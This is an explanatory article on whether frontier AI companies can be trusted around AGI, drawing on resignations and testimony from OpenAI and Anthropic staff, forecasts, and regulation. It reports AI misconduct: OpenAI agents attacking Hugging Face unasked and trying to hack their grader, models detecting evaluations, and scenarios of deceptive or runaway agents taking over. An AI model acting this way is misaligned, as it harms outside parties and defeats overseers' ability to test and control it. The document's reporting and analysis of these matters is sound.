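# Can AI companies be trusted with artificial general intelligence? The doubts of employees who left

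## AGI timelines and the question of trust

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2022, and part of his job was to forecast the future of AI. Gizmodo reported that he resigned in April 2024. On his profile at the web forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo writes that he quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Building it is a stated goal of the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. Other researchers have since left with similar fears. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported in September 2026 that one of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic.

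Kokotajlo's sentence is narrower than it first looks. He does not accuse OpenAI of a particular wrong in 2024. He makes a prediction about how the company will act at one moment in the future, when it has AGI or is about to have it. That makes the charge hard to check, because nobody can audit conduct that has not happened yet. The evidence has to be indirect: how the company behaves now, with less at stake, and what pressures it will face then. (He had a second motive too. In Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) he told senators that he had also wanted to speak more freely about the industry.)

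### What counts as AGI

OpenAI describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", a phrase TIME quoted in its 2024 profile of Kokotajlo. In September 2026, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Under the definition in its opening essay, an AI counts as AGI only if it can match the human brain in every kind of thinking, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. A model that outdoes every mathematician but fails at a task any office junior picks up in a week might count as AGI on a generous reading of OpenAI's phrase, but not under DeepMind's definition, which requires every capability.

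People who had seen much the same evidence disagreed in this way that month. After OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the Financial Times that it was too early to say so. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman offered a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

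The definition of AGI matters for trust because a company that picks its own definition also picks the date by which it must keep its promises about AGI. If Brockman is right, "the time of AGI" has begun, and outsiders can start judging Kokotajlo's prediction by what OpenAI is doing today. If Legg is right, it is too early to do so because AGI has not arrived.

Superintelligence is further off. Kokotajlo defined it for the senators as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round, might make the gap between AGI and superintelligence short. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Each round would also have to preserve alignment,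 meaning that the AI pursues the aims its developers intend.

### When people expect it

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and a single year is a poor way to state one. Readers of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) took its title as the date its authors expected. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives several dates for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Someone could honestly summarize his forecast as "it may be here next year" or as "it is probably years away".

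Company leaders used to name the year by which they expected AGI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collected the forecasts current in early 2025: 2026 or 2027 from Anthropic, before 2029 from OpenAI, and 2030 from Google DeepMind. Amodei's standard was AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". Outside the companies, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of Anthropic's prediction coming true at around 6%, using its author's own definition.

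By late 2026 the leaders' language had become more urgent and less exact. The DeepMind Institute's essay says only that its authors expect the remaining gaps in AI's abilities "to be closed soon". The earlier forecast gave a date, but Amodei's September 2026 essay instead expresses a worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

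Independent forecasters still put numbers on their timelines. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. Its August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), tracks a milestone short of AGI called the Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In November, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Kokotajlo alongside Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind and is more sceptical of a sudden takeoff. The longest forecast comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters, and appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* of June 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, explains that LEAP's definition of AGI requires the AI to beat top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more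 than five times the cost of a human.

| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 (Kokotajlo) | AI carries out the whole AI research process | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 (Patel) | The same | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 (Patel) | An "intelligence explosion" yields AIs more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
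| Erdil, November 2026 (Patel) | The same | 10–20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 (Patel) | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| One AI Futures Project author, August 2026 (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| LEAP experts, June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, on LEAP's definition | Median 2050 |

Some of that spread comes from differences in how people define terms, but Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what would happen if AI systems improved AI research while the supply of computing power stayed fixed. Kokotajlo expects each gain to help produce the next, so that progress speeds up a great deal. Erdil thinks the evidence so far doesn't justify much confidence in that feedback loop.

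LEAP's 2050 date also needs careful reading, because the institute asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, and Huang, Brockman and Legg have already shown how slowly agreement might come. Kokotajlo's numbers are an informed person's judgement rather than a measurement, and their weakness is that they change. Between late September and late November, the date by which he gives even odds of automated research moved about a year earlier.

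Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Extending Amodei's forecast from early 2025 in the same proportion gives a date anywhere between 2026 and the early 2030s. This is a rough calculation, since a good record over 18 months doesn't show that someone can predict AGI, but it does make it hard to dismiss the leaders' dates as salesmanship.

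The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which bears directly on trust. If companies or governments deliberately slowed down, the forecast dates would be later.

### The argument in steps

Kokotajlo's one sentence compresses a longer argument:

1. AGI may arrive within years.
2. Decisions made around that time could be catastrophic.
3. Binding outside rules may not exist by then.
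4. So a great deal depends on how the companies choose to behave.
5. There is reason to doubt that they will behave well.

Stix and colleagues describe the two main versions of the claim about catastrophe. In the first, a company might hand its AI research to systems that covertly pursue their own aims, and lose control of what those systems build. In the second, the systems could work as intended but give a handful of people power that nobody outside can see or check. Kokotajlo fears both. In an interview published as *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he imagines one to five companies running a million copies each of their best few AIs, so that "basically 10 minds" decide almost everything.

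This is also where there is most room for informed doubt. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, an outside assessment, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but says that the resulting acceleration and the risks are less well understood. It still recommends some preparation. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed here, about how well future AIs will treat people and how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem rather nice.

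The United States had few rules on AI in September 2026. JB Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Common Dreams that the country's only protections were "completely voluntary". Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan bill, which Semafor described as the only one with a chance before 2027, but they had not yet released the text. The EU, by contrast, has a binding AI Act. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the EU and the United States, and found that the word "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release. This matters because companies use their most advanced systems in-house first, so a law that applies only when a product goes on sale would miss the period that worries Kokotajlo most.

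That period is governed largely by the company's own safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues examined how companies governed their internal use of advanced AI and concluded that such governance "appears absent".

A long timeline does its damage to the claim about missing rules. If AGI comes in 2050, legislatures have 24 years to write laws and train inspectors, and the people now running OpenAI and Anthropic will mostly have retired. Less then rides on the character of any one company. A long timeline leaves the danger itself untouched, and it does nothing to show that companies behave well when left alone. A short one does not prove the employees right either: someone could expect AGI next year and think OpenAI will handle it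 admirably. (A near date may also weaken a company's concern for its reputation, which is a matter of competition.)

The median is the wrong number for settling this, though. Erdil's median is 2040, but Erdil still allows a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years. Anyone who accepts those figures has to plan for roughly a one-in-seven chance that the companies' conduct will matter a great deal before 2030, under whatever rules exist by then. Patel had expected a debate, but the two guests agreed that the world needs a plan at either probability.

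### Ability, candour and restraint

"Would behave responsibly" covers at least three things: the *ability* to manage the risk with methods that work, the *candour* to tell the truth about the risk even when it is embarrassing, and the *restraint* to give up money or some of a lead over rivals to reduce the risk. A company can have one of these without the others.

In the summer of 2026, about a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the system that was grading their work. According to Kokotajlo, the agents had been through some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. In September, PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced six more instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour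 by its models. OpenAI showed some candour by volunteering the list, but the behaviour it described casts doubt on the company's ability. Its candour also appears limited, because Kokotajlo told the Senate that METR, an outside evaluator, could investigate only one of several incidents and had six days on the premises to do it.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a company lacks knowledge or honesty. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that at a New York City Council hearing in October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk of losing control of AI was. They may have been honestly admitting that nobody knows, which is rather alarming, or they may have been evading the question.

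Anthropic is the better example of restraint. Amodei's essay is unusually frank for a chief executive. He writes that AI companies must slow down, and that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic too. He commits Anthropic, whatever its rivals do, to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. But he makes limits on the pace of progress depend on coordination with other companies, and counts it as an advantage that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial position. His reason is that holding back could leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Still, restraint here means accepting a loss, and Anthropic had not promised to accept one by slowing down without other companies.

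Kokotajlo told the senators that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all endorsed pacing, the deliberate slowing of gains in capability, but "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development. Kokotajlo said he would change his mind if they cut that to something like 10%. Progress towards automated research would then slow, he argued, and outsiders could see the restraint in the trend lines without taking anyone's word for it.

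## What people who left OpenAI said, 2024 to 2025

Kokotajlo had asked OpenAI for something similar while he still worked there. In 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", which meant putting more of OpenAI's effort into protection against the dangers of AI and less into building better models. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree, but nothing much changed. Kokotajlo told this to The New York Times for a June 2024 report that the NZ Herald also carried. Outsiders can't check the account because it is his memory of a private conversation.

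Altman later moved towards Kokotajlo's position, about three years after the plea and only once something had gone wrong. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By August OpenAI was slowing its work on frontier models over safety concerns, as Albergotti (2026) noted in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*.

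### Kokotajlo's forecasts and a test in India

When Kokotajlo quit, he gave his team the same reason that appears on his LessWrong profile. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he wrote in an email, and he worried that the company was "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". Later that year he told TIME that a sane civilization would not go ahead with such powerful technology "until we had some better idea of what we were doing".

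In a previous job at an AI safety organisation, he had thought AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he put the chance that it would arrive by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

According to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, his median forecast was mid-2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and the end of 2029 by that August. A later version of the article put it in the 2030s by November 2025. In autumn 2026 he was back to 2027 or 2028, but for automated AI research, a different milestone.

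The complaint in Kokotajlo's email, that OpenAI was unprepared and in a hurry, doesn't depend on his 2027 forecast. He soon pushed his median forecast back by several years and still held that view. A later date does make the complaint less urgent, since it gives OpenAI longer to become ready.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board", which was meant to review new models for major risks before their public release. Kokotajlo said that such procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. He gave the example of a new version of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which the company began quietly testing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model, which was still unreleased. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the test. He said that when the board found out, it did nothing to stop a wider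 release.

This charge is easy to check in principle because it names a company, a product, a country and a skipped procedure. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied it in June 2024. He said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor to the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Later reporting on Altman's brief removal as chief executive also described a Microsoft test of the unreleased GPT-4 in India, which counts against the denial. But Kokotajlo's claim about the missing approval was second-hand. If he was right, Microsoft broke the rule, and OpenAI was at fault for letting it pass.

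Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times report, and warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would "likely leave disappointed". That description seems fair, but he was mostly making a prediction, which doesn't depend on there having been a scandal.

OpenAI replied in general terms. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was needed. Held pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline in response to the charge that OpenAI discouraged criticism. When The Markup (2024) asked in August about Kokotajlo and the treatment of whistleblowers, another spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said company policy protected employees' right to raise issues. Neither spokesperson addressed what the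 safety board had done.

### Leike and Krueger on OpenAI's priorities

Jan Leike had been at OpenAI for about three years and was its head of alignment. He and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Sutskever left the same week as Leike, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI.

In a series of posts that Fortune (2024) reported on 17 May, Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He wanted the company to put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring, alignment and effects on society. He was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there". He gave no date for AGI, but he thought OpenAI was long overdue in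 getting serious about it.

Leike's best-known line, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", is hard to test because culture leaves few records. His remark about computing power is better evidence. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Alignment researchers need computing power to try out their methods on real models, and large models are expensive to run. Leike published no figures, but his charge could be checked, because OpenAI must know how much computing power each team asked for and how much it got. That summer, senators sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it would honour its pledge to give safety research 20% of its computing resources (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

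Altman first conceded that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Brockman then posted a longer note, which Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) set beside Leike's charges:

- On products, they wrote that they did not yet know when future systems would reach OpenAI's safety bar for release, "and it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".
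- On preparation, they agreed that "the future is going to be harder than the past" and that safety work had to keep up with each new model.
- On the team's computing power, they wrote nothing.

The statement about release dates is a real answer that outsiders could hold OpenAI to. OpenAI's silence on computing power is harder to excuse, because Leike had run the team in question and OpenAI had just disbanded it, though the company said it was redistributing the work internally. Axios wrote that the departures might show a deeper split within OpenAI or might be "the last gasp of dissent over the firm's strategy of speed", but Leike could have been right in either case.

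Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, resigned on 14 May and announced it the following week. In posts quoted by Business Insider, she said she had made her decision independently and had given notice a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. "I share their concerns," she wrote, adding that she had others of her own. So she wasn't simply following them, though people who work together can influence each other's views.

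Krueger's list was broader than Leike's and less about the future. She wanted better decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and policy enforcement. She also wanted OpenAI to take more care in how it used its technology and do more about its effects on inequality, rights and the environment. People who don't believe in AGI could share all these concerns. She also worried that tech companies in general could disempower the people trying to hold them to account, according to *Another OpenAI departure signals safety concerns*. An auditor could examine documentation or policy enforcement, but Krueger described no specific failure in the posts that these outlets quoted. The Mainstream quoted her saying that she admired and adored her teammates.

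### Saunders before the Senate

William Saunders resigned in February 2024 and at first would not explain why. In June he told The New York Times that he had not signed up for an attitude of "let's put things out into the world and see what happens". In September he told a Senate subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), that he had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and thought AGI "plausible" in as little as three years.

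Saunders had a personal reason to find that date believable. As a teenager he had trained for years for an international computer science competition. Days before the hearing, OpenAI had announced a system called o1, which he said had gone from failing to qualify for that competition to winning a gold medal, beating his own result. His estimate of the danger was lower than Kokotajlo's 70%, though both men left over the risk. Haggstrom, a blogger, quotes Saunders putting the chance of something potentially "catastrophically dangerous within about three years" at 10% or more. The three years run until September 2027, so the forecast is still open.

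In the most useful part of his testimony, Saunders told the senators that OpenAI had gone through long periods with vulnerabilities that "would have allowed me or hundreds of other engineers" to bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not allege that anyone had stolen them. He was describing access he believed he had himself, which makes his claim stronger than a report of what colleagues said. Anyone with OpenAI's security records could confirm or refute it.

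Saunders also explained why he doubted that any company could control AGI. Developers train current systems by having people reward them when they *appear* to be doing the right thing. A sufficiently capable system could learn to manipulate those people, or could behave well only until its release. The superalignment team's job was to find a better method. "Ultimately, we had to figure it out as we went along," Saunders said, calling that "a terrifying prospect" when the possible harm was catastrophic.

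His accusation that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its testing is vaguer, since he gave the senators no example. He did credit OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests. He expected the company to answer that it was improving, but said that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

Saunders said he resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI." By saying "by themselves," he left open the possibility that the company could behave well under supervision. He told the senators that the whole industry had incentives to develop quickly, and asked them for outside testing and independent oversight.

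### The letter on SB 1047

Saunders and Kokotajlo had already written jointly to California's leaders about SB 1047, a state bill that would have required AI developers to publish a safety and security protocol. It would also have protected whistleblowers who went to the state's attorney general, and allowed penalties for companies that misled the public if harm followed. OpenAI lobbied against the bill. On 22 August 2024, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told the governor and the leaders of the legislature that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by this.

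They wrote that they had resigned from OpenAI because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems". Those three adverbs roughly correspond to ability, candour and restraint, and the letter gives evidence for each. Unlike most farewell posts, it also lists incidents, some of which are much easier for an outsider to check than others.

The claim about exit agreements is the best established. OpenAI had told departing staff to give up the right to criticise it or risk losing their equity, and Altman, who said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known, promised to drop the clauses. It was also public knowledge that Bing's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had threatened users, although the chatbot was Microsoft's product. Two months after Microsoft's denial, the two men now stated flatly that GPT-4 had been released in India "in direct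 violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". They also accused OpenAI of boasting of strict internal security despite a major breach, and of firing a colleague partly for raising security concerns. The breach can be checked, but the reasons for the firing are much harder to verify because they depend on what the managers were thinking.

Saunders and Kokotajlo admitted that none of this had caused a catastrophe. They argued that this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. They may well be right, but the lack of disasters is equally consistent with a company having good safety procedures, so the evidence for their argument has to come from the incidents themselves.

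Altman had told Congress that he wanted government intervention and had once said that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation". A person can favour regulation and still think a particular law is badly drafted, so opposing one bill does not make that a lie. Saunders and Kokotajlo argued more persuasively that OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The bill would mainly have added a duty to show the public that the company was keeping those commitments. OpenAI argued that the matter belonged with the federal government and that developers might leave California. Saunders and Kokotajlo answered that Congress was not going to act, and that the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based.

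They distinguished between the companies, noting that Anthropic had raised specific concerns, asked for changes (some of which they disliked) and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. They ended by hoping that OpenAI, with appropriate regulation, might yet live up to its mission. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

### Brundage and Campbell on readiness

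Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that the world was not ready either.

Brundage immediately qualified this verdict. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute it, and he distinguished being unready today from being off course to be ready when the time comes. Whether OpenAI was on course would depend on its safety culture, on regulation and on how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He thought recent additions to the board were a step in the right direction. He also disliked the word AGI because it suggests a single threshold. By readiness he meant the ability to develop, release and govern *increasingly* capable systems safely.

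Brundage thanked Sam Altman, among others, for comments on earlier versions of the post. Brundage may have softened it for his former boss, but Altman also had a chance to object to the sentence saying that no company was ready, and it stayed in.

Brundage's reasons for leaving were milder than his assessment. He wanted to be less biased, he had already told the board what he thought the gaps were, and he wanted to publish more freely. He wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and that he had helped draft OpenAI's, but that for him they had "become too much". Fortune (2024) mentioned this alongside an earlier episode in which Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Brundage mentions no paper that OpenAI suppressed, so outsiders have no specific case to check.

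OpenAI offered to support Brundage's next project with funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and said it would not ask to review his work before publication. Brundage appreciated the offer but had not decided whether to accept it, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

Brundage worried most about the industry as a whole. He argued that some of the harm from the risks companies create would fall on others, and that companies can't easily verify one another's safety, so each suspects the others of cutting corners and is tempted to do the same. He said explicitly that he was not singling out OpenAI. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years at most. He still thought working at OpenAI was worthwhile for most people. Obsolete's *End of an Era* called his exit another sign that "OpenAI,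 as we knew it, is dead", which goes well beyond anything he wrote.

When Brundage left, OpenAI dispersed his team, which led his colleague Rosie Campbell to leave too. She had joined in 2021 and worked with him on policy, including tests for dangerous capabilities. In a farewell message to colleagues in late 2024, she wrote that she was "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year and no longer saw a place at OpenAI for this kind of work.

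Without accusing anyone, Campbell reminded colleagues that the mission was not simply to "build AGI", asked them to say true things even when inconvenient, and suggested that the current approach to safety might not be enough for "the vastly more powerful systems we think could arrive this decade". The "we" implies that a short timeline was an ordinary view among the people Campbell was writing to. The message's one checkable claim, that OpenAI had dissolved the team, is true, and Brundage had described where its members were going.

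### Adler on the race

Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI on both product launches and more speculative long-term systems, announced his exit in January 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted him as writing that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and that, when he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would make it that far.

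Adler wrote, in a passage quoted by OODA Loop, that no lab had a solution to alignment and that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time". He called the situation "a really bad equilibrium"; in economics, an equilibrium is a situation that no participant can improve by changing course alone. Even if one lab wanted to develop AGI responsibly, he argued, others could still cut corners to catch up, and that pushed everyone to go faster.

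In one example from that same week, Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, Fortune reported. Eight months earlier, Altman and Brockman had written that it was fine for safety to delay a release. Bringing a release forward doesn't break that promise if the model has already passed its safety tests, but it does show that a competitor changed OpenAI's timetable within days.

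### Whom they blamed

| Who, and when they left | Ability | Candour | Restraint | Where the blame fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders, February 2024 | Nobody knows how to control AGI; poor internal security | Security claims that did not match the facts | Release put ahead of rigorous testing | OpenAI and industry-wide incentives |
| Kokotajlo, April 2024 | "We aren't ready" | Exit agreements that silenced critics | Rushing ahead; a safety board that rarely slowed releases | Mainly OpenAI |
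| Leike, May 2024 | Not on course to solve the hard problems | – | Products ahead of safety; too little computing power for his team | OpenAI |
| Krueger, May 2024 | Weak decision-making and policy enforcement | Too little transparency and documentation | Too little care in using its own technology | OpenAI, and tech companies generally |
| Brundage, October 2024 | No company is ready | Limits on what he could publish | Incentives to cut corners | Conditions all companies face |
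| Campbell, late 2024 | Current approach may not be enough | A plea to say inconvenient truths | A reminder that the mission is more than building AGI | OpenAI, gently |
| Adler, announced January 2025 | No lab has solved alignment | – | A race that pushes everyone to speed up | Conditions all companies face |

Some of these placements are debatable. Campbell's entries are closer to advice than to accusations, and Krueger's complaint about policy enforcement could go under "restraint".

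Everyone in the table had doubts about ability, but on the central problem of controlling AGI, those doubts barely distinguish OpenAI from its competitors. If nobody knows how to control AGI, then Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't know either. The case against OpenAI in particular has to rest on whether it told the truth about its own weaknesses (candour) and whether it moved faster than it had to (restraint). The best-documented complaint, about the exit agreements, concerns candour. Most of the complaints about restraint are judgements about priorities. The exceptions are Leike's complaint about computing power and the complaint about the test in India.

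The right remedy depends on whose view in the last column is correct. If Leike is right, different leaders or a different company might do better, but if Adler is right, even a careful company would face the same pressure to hurry. Brundage and Adler also worked at OpenAI and saw many of the same events as Leike, so they probably differ from him in emphasis. Adler blamed the race but still held OpenAI responsible for its own conduct. In 2025 he joined Kokotajlo, Krueger and others in an open letter opposing OpenAI's plans to restructure itself, Fortune reported.

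## The 2026 resignations at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In the 2024 complaints, Saunders and Kokotajlo compared Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 favourably with OpenAI's. Anthropic had long presented itself as the more careful company, and Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that departing staff had aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI. But on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly."

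Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at the two companies researching pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, so his job was to make models more capable rather than safe. He said he was leaving the industry. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

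### Coxon's seven posts

Coxon expected that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", and he saw no sign of progress slowing. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. This claim about his colleagues' beliefs could be true even if they are wrong about the danger. Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press to sound sensible, though he had heard the same people express fear in private. Outsiders can't check those private conversations, but the people who took part can say whether he is right.

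He criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

Leike's complaints in 2024 left open the possibility that a more careful company would do better. Coxon had gone to Anthropic, the company with the most careful reputation, and found it racing too. Although he named only two companies, his reasoning applies to any company that believes its rivals are worse.

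He also questioned whether a company should be making this decision at all. He wrote that entering the "endgame" was "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Slack is an office messaging app). Rushing to solve alignment should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. This objection would stand even if everyone at Anthropic were competent, honest and well-meaning, because those qualities don't give a company the right to take risks on everyone else's behalf.

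Coxon thought that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies on the pace of AI development more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by asking researchers still at the companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and urged them to consider calling for different conditions.

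Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. This is only half fair, because Coxon named a pacing agreement and a temporary ban, though he did not say who would impose the ban, how long it would last or how anyone would check that companies complied.

In an interview the day after his thread, he narrowed the accusation. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported him saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This is slightly at odds with "neither company is acting responsibly", which is in the present tense. The two statements are consistent if the irresponsible act is joining the race at all, rather than breaking a safety rule. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic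 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads him similarly, as calling the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

In the interview, Coxon also told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help people justify pushing ahead. He said it was now "just a daily fact" that models recognize when someone is testing them, which bears on companies' ability to evaluate their models. Two years earlier, Saunders had warned the Senate that a model might behave well only until its release.

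### What his colleagues endorsed

According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Anthropic eventually told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. Some of the companies' employees spoke much more openly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Stanciuc quotes him as adding that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

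Samuel Marks leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team. Posting in a personal capacity, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that nobody can yet align these systems reliably, and that existing techniques only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

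The table sets their posts beside Coxon's claims. A dash means that neither Nolan nor Stanciuc reported a reply on that point.

| Coxon's claim | Hubinger | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Agreed | Agreed, and said senior staff worry most |
| It could happen by the end of this decade | Over 10% within the next ten years | – |
| Companies carry on because they fear worse rivals | – | Agreed, and added commercial pressure |
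| Nobody yet understands how to make superintelligence safe | No plan yet, and not clearly on track to have one | No reliable method, only nudges |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Anthropic is "trying its best" | – |
| A temporary ban may be necessary | – | – |

Commentators overstated these replies. Hubinger was speaking of the next ten years, to 2036, but paddo's summary has him putting the risk at over 10% "this decade". Stanciuc writes that Hubinger said his employer was not on a path to finding a plan, but he had said it was not *clearly* on track, so it might still find one.

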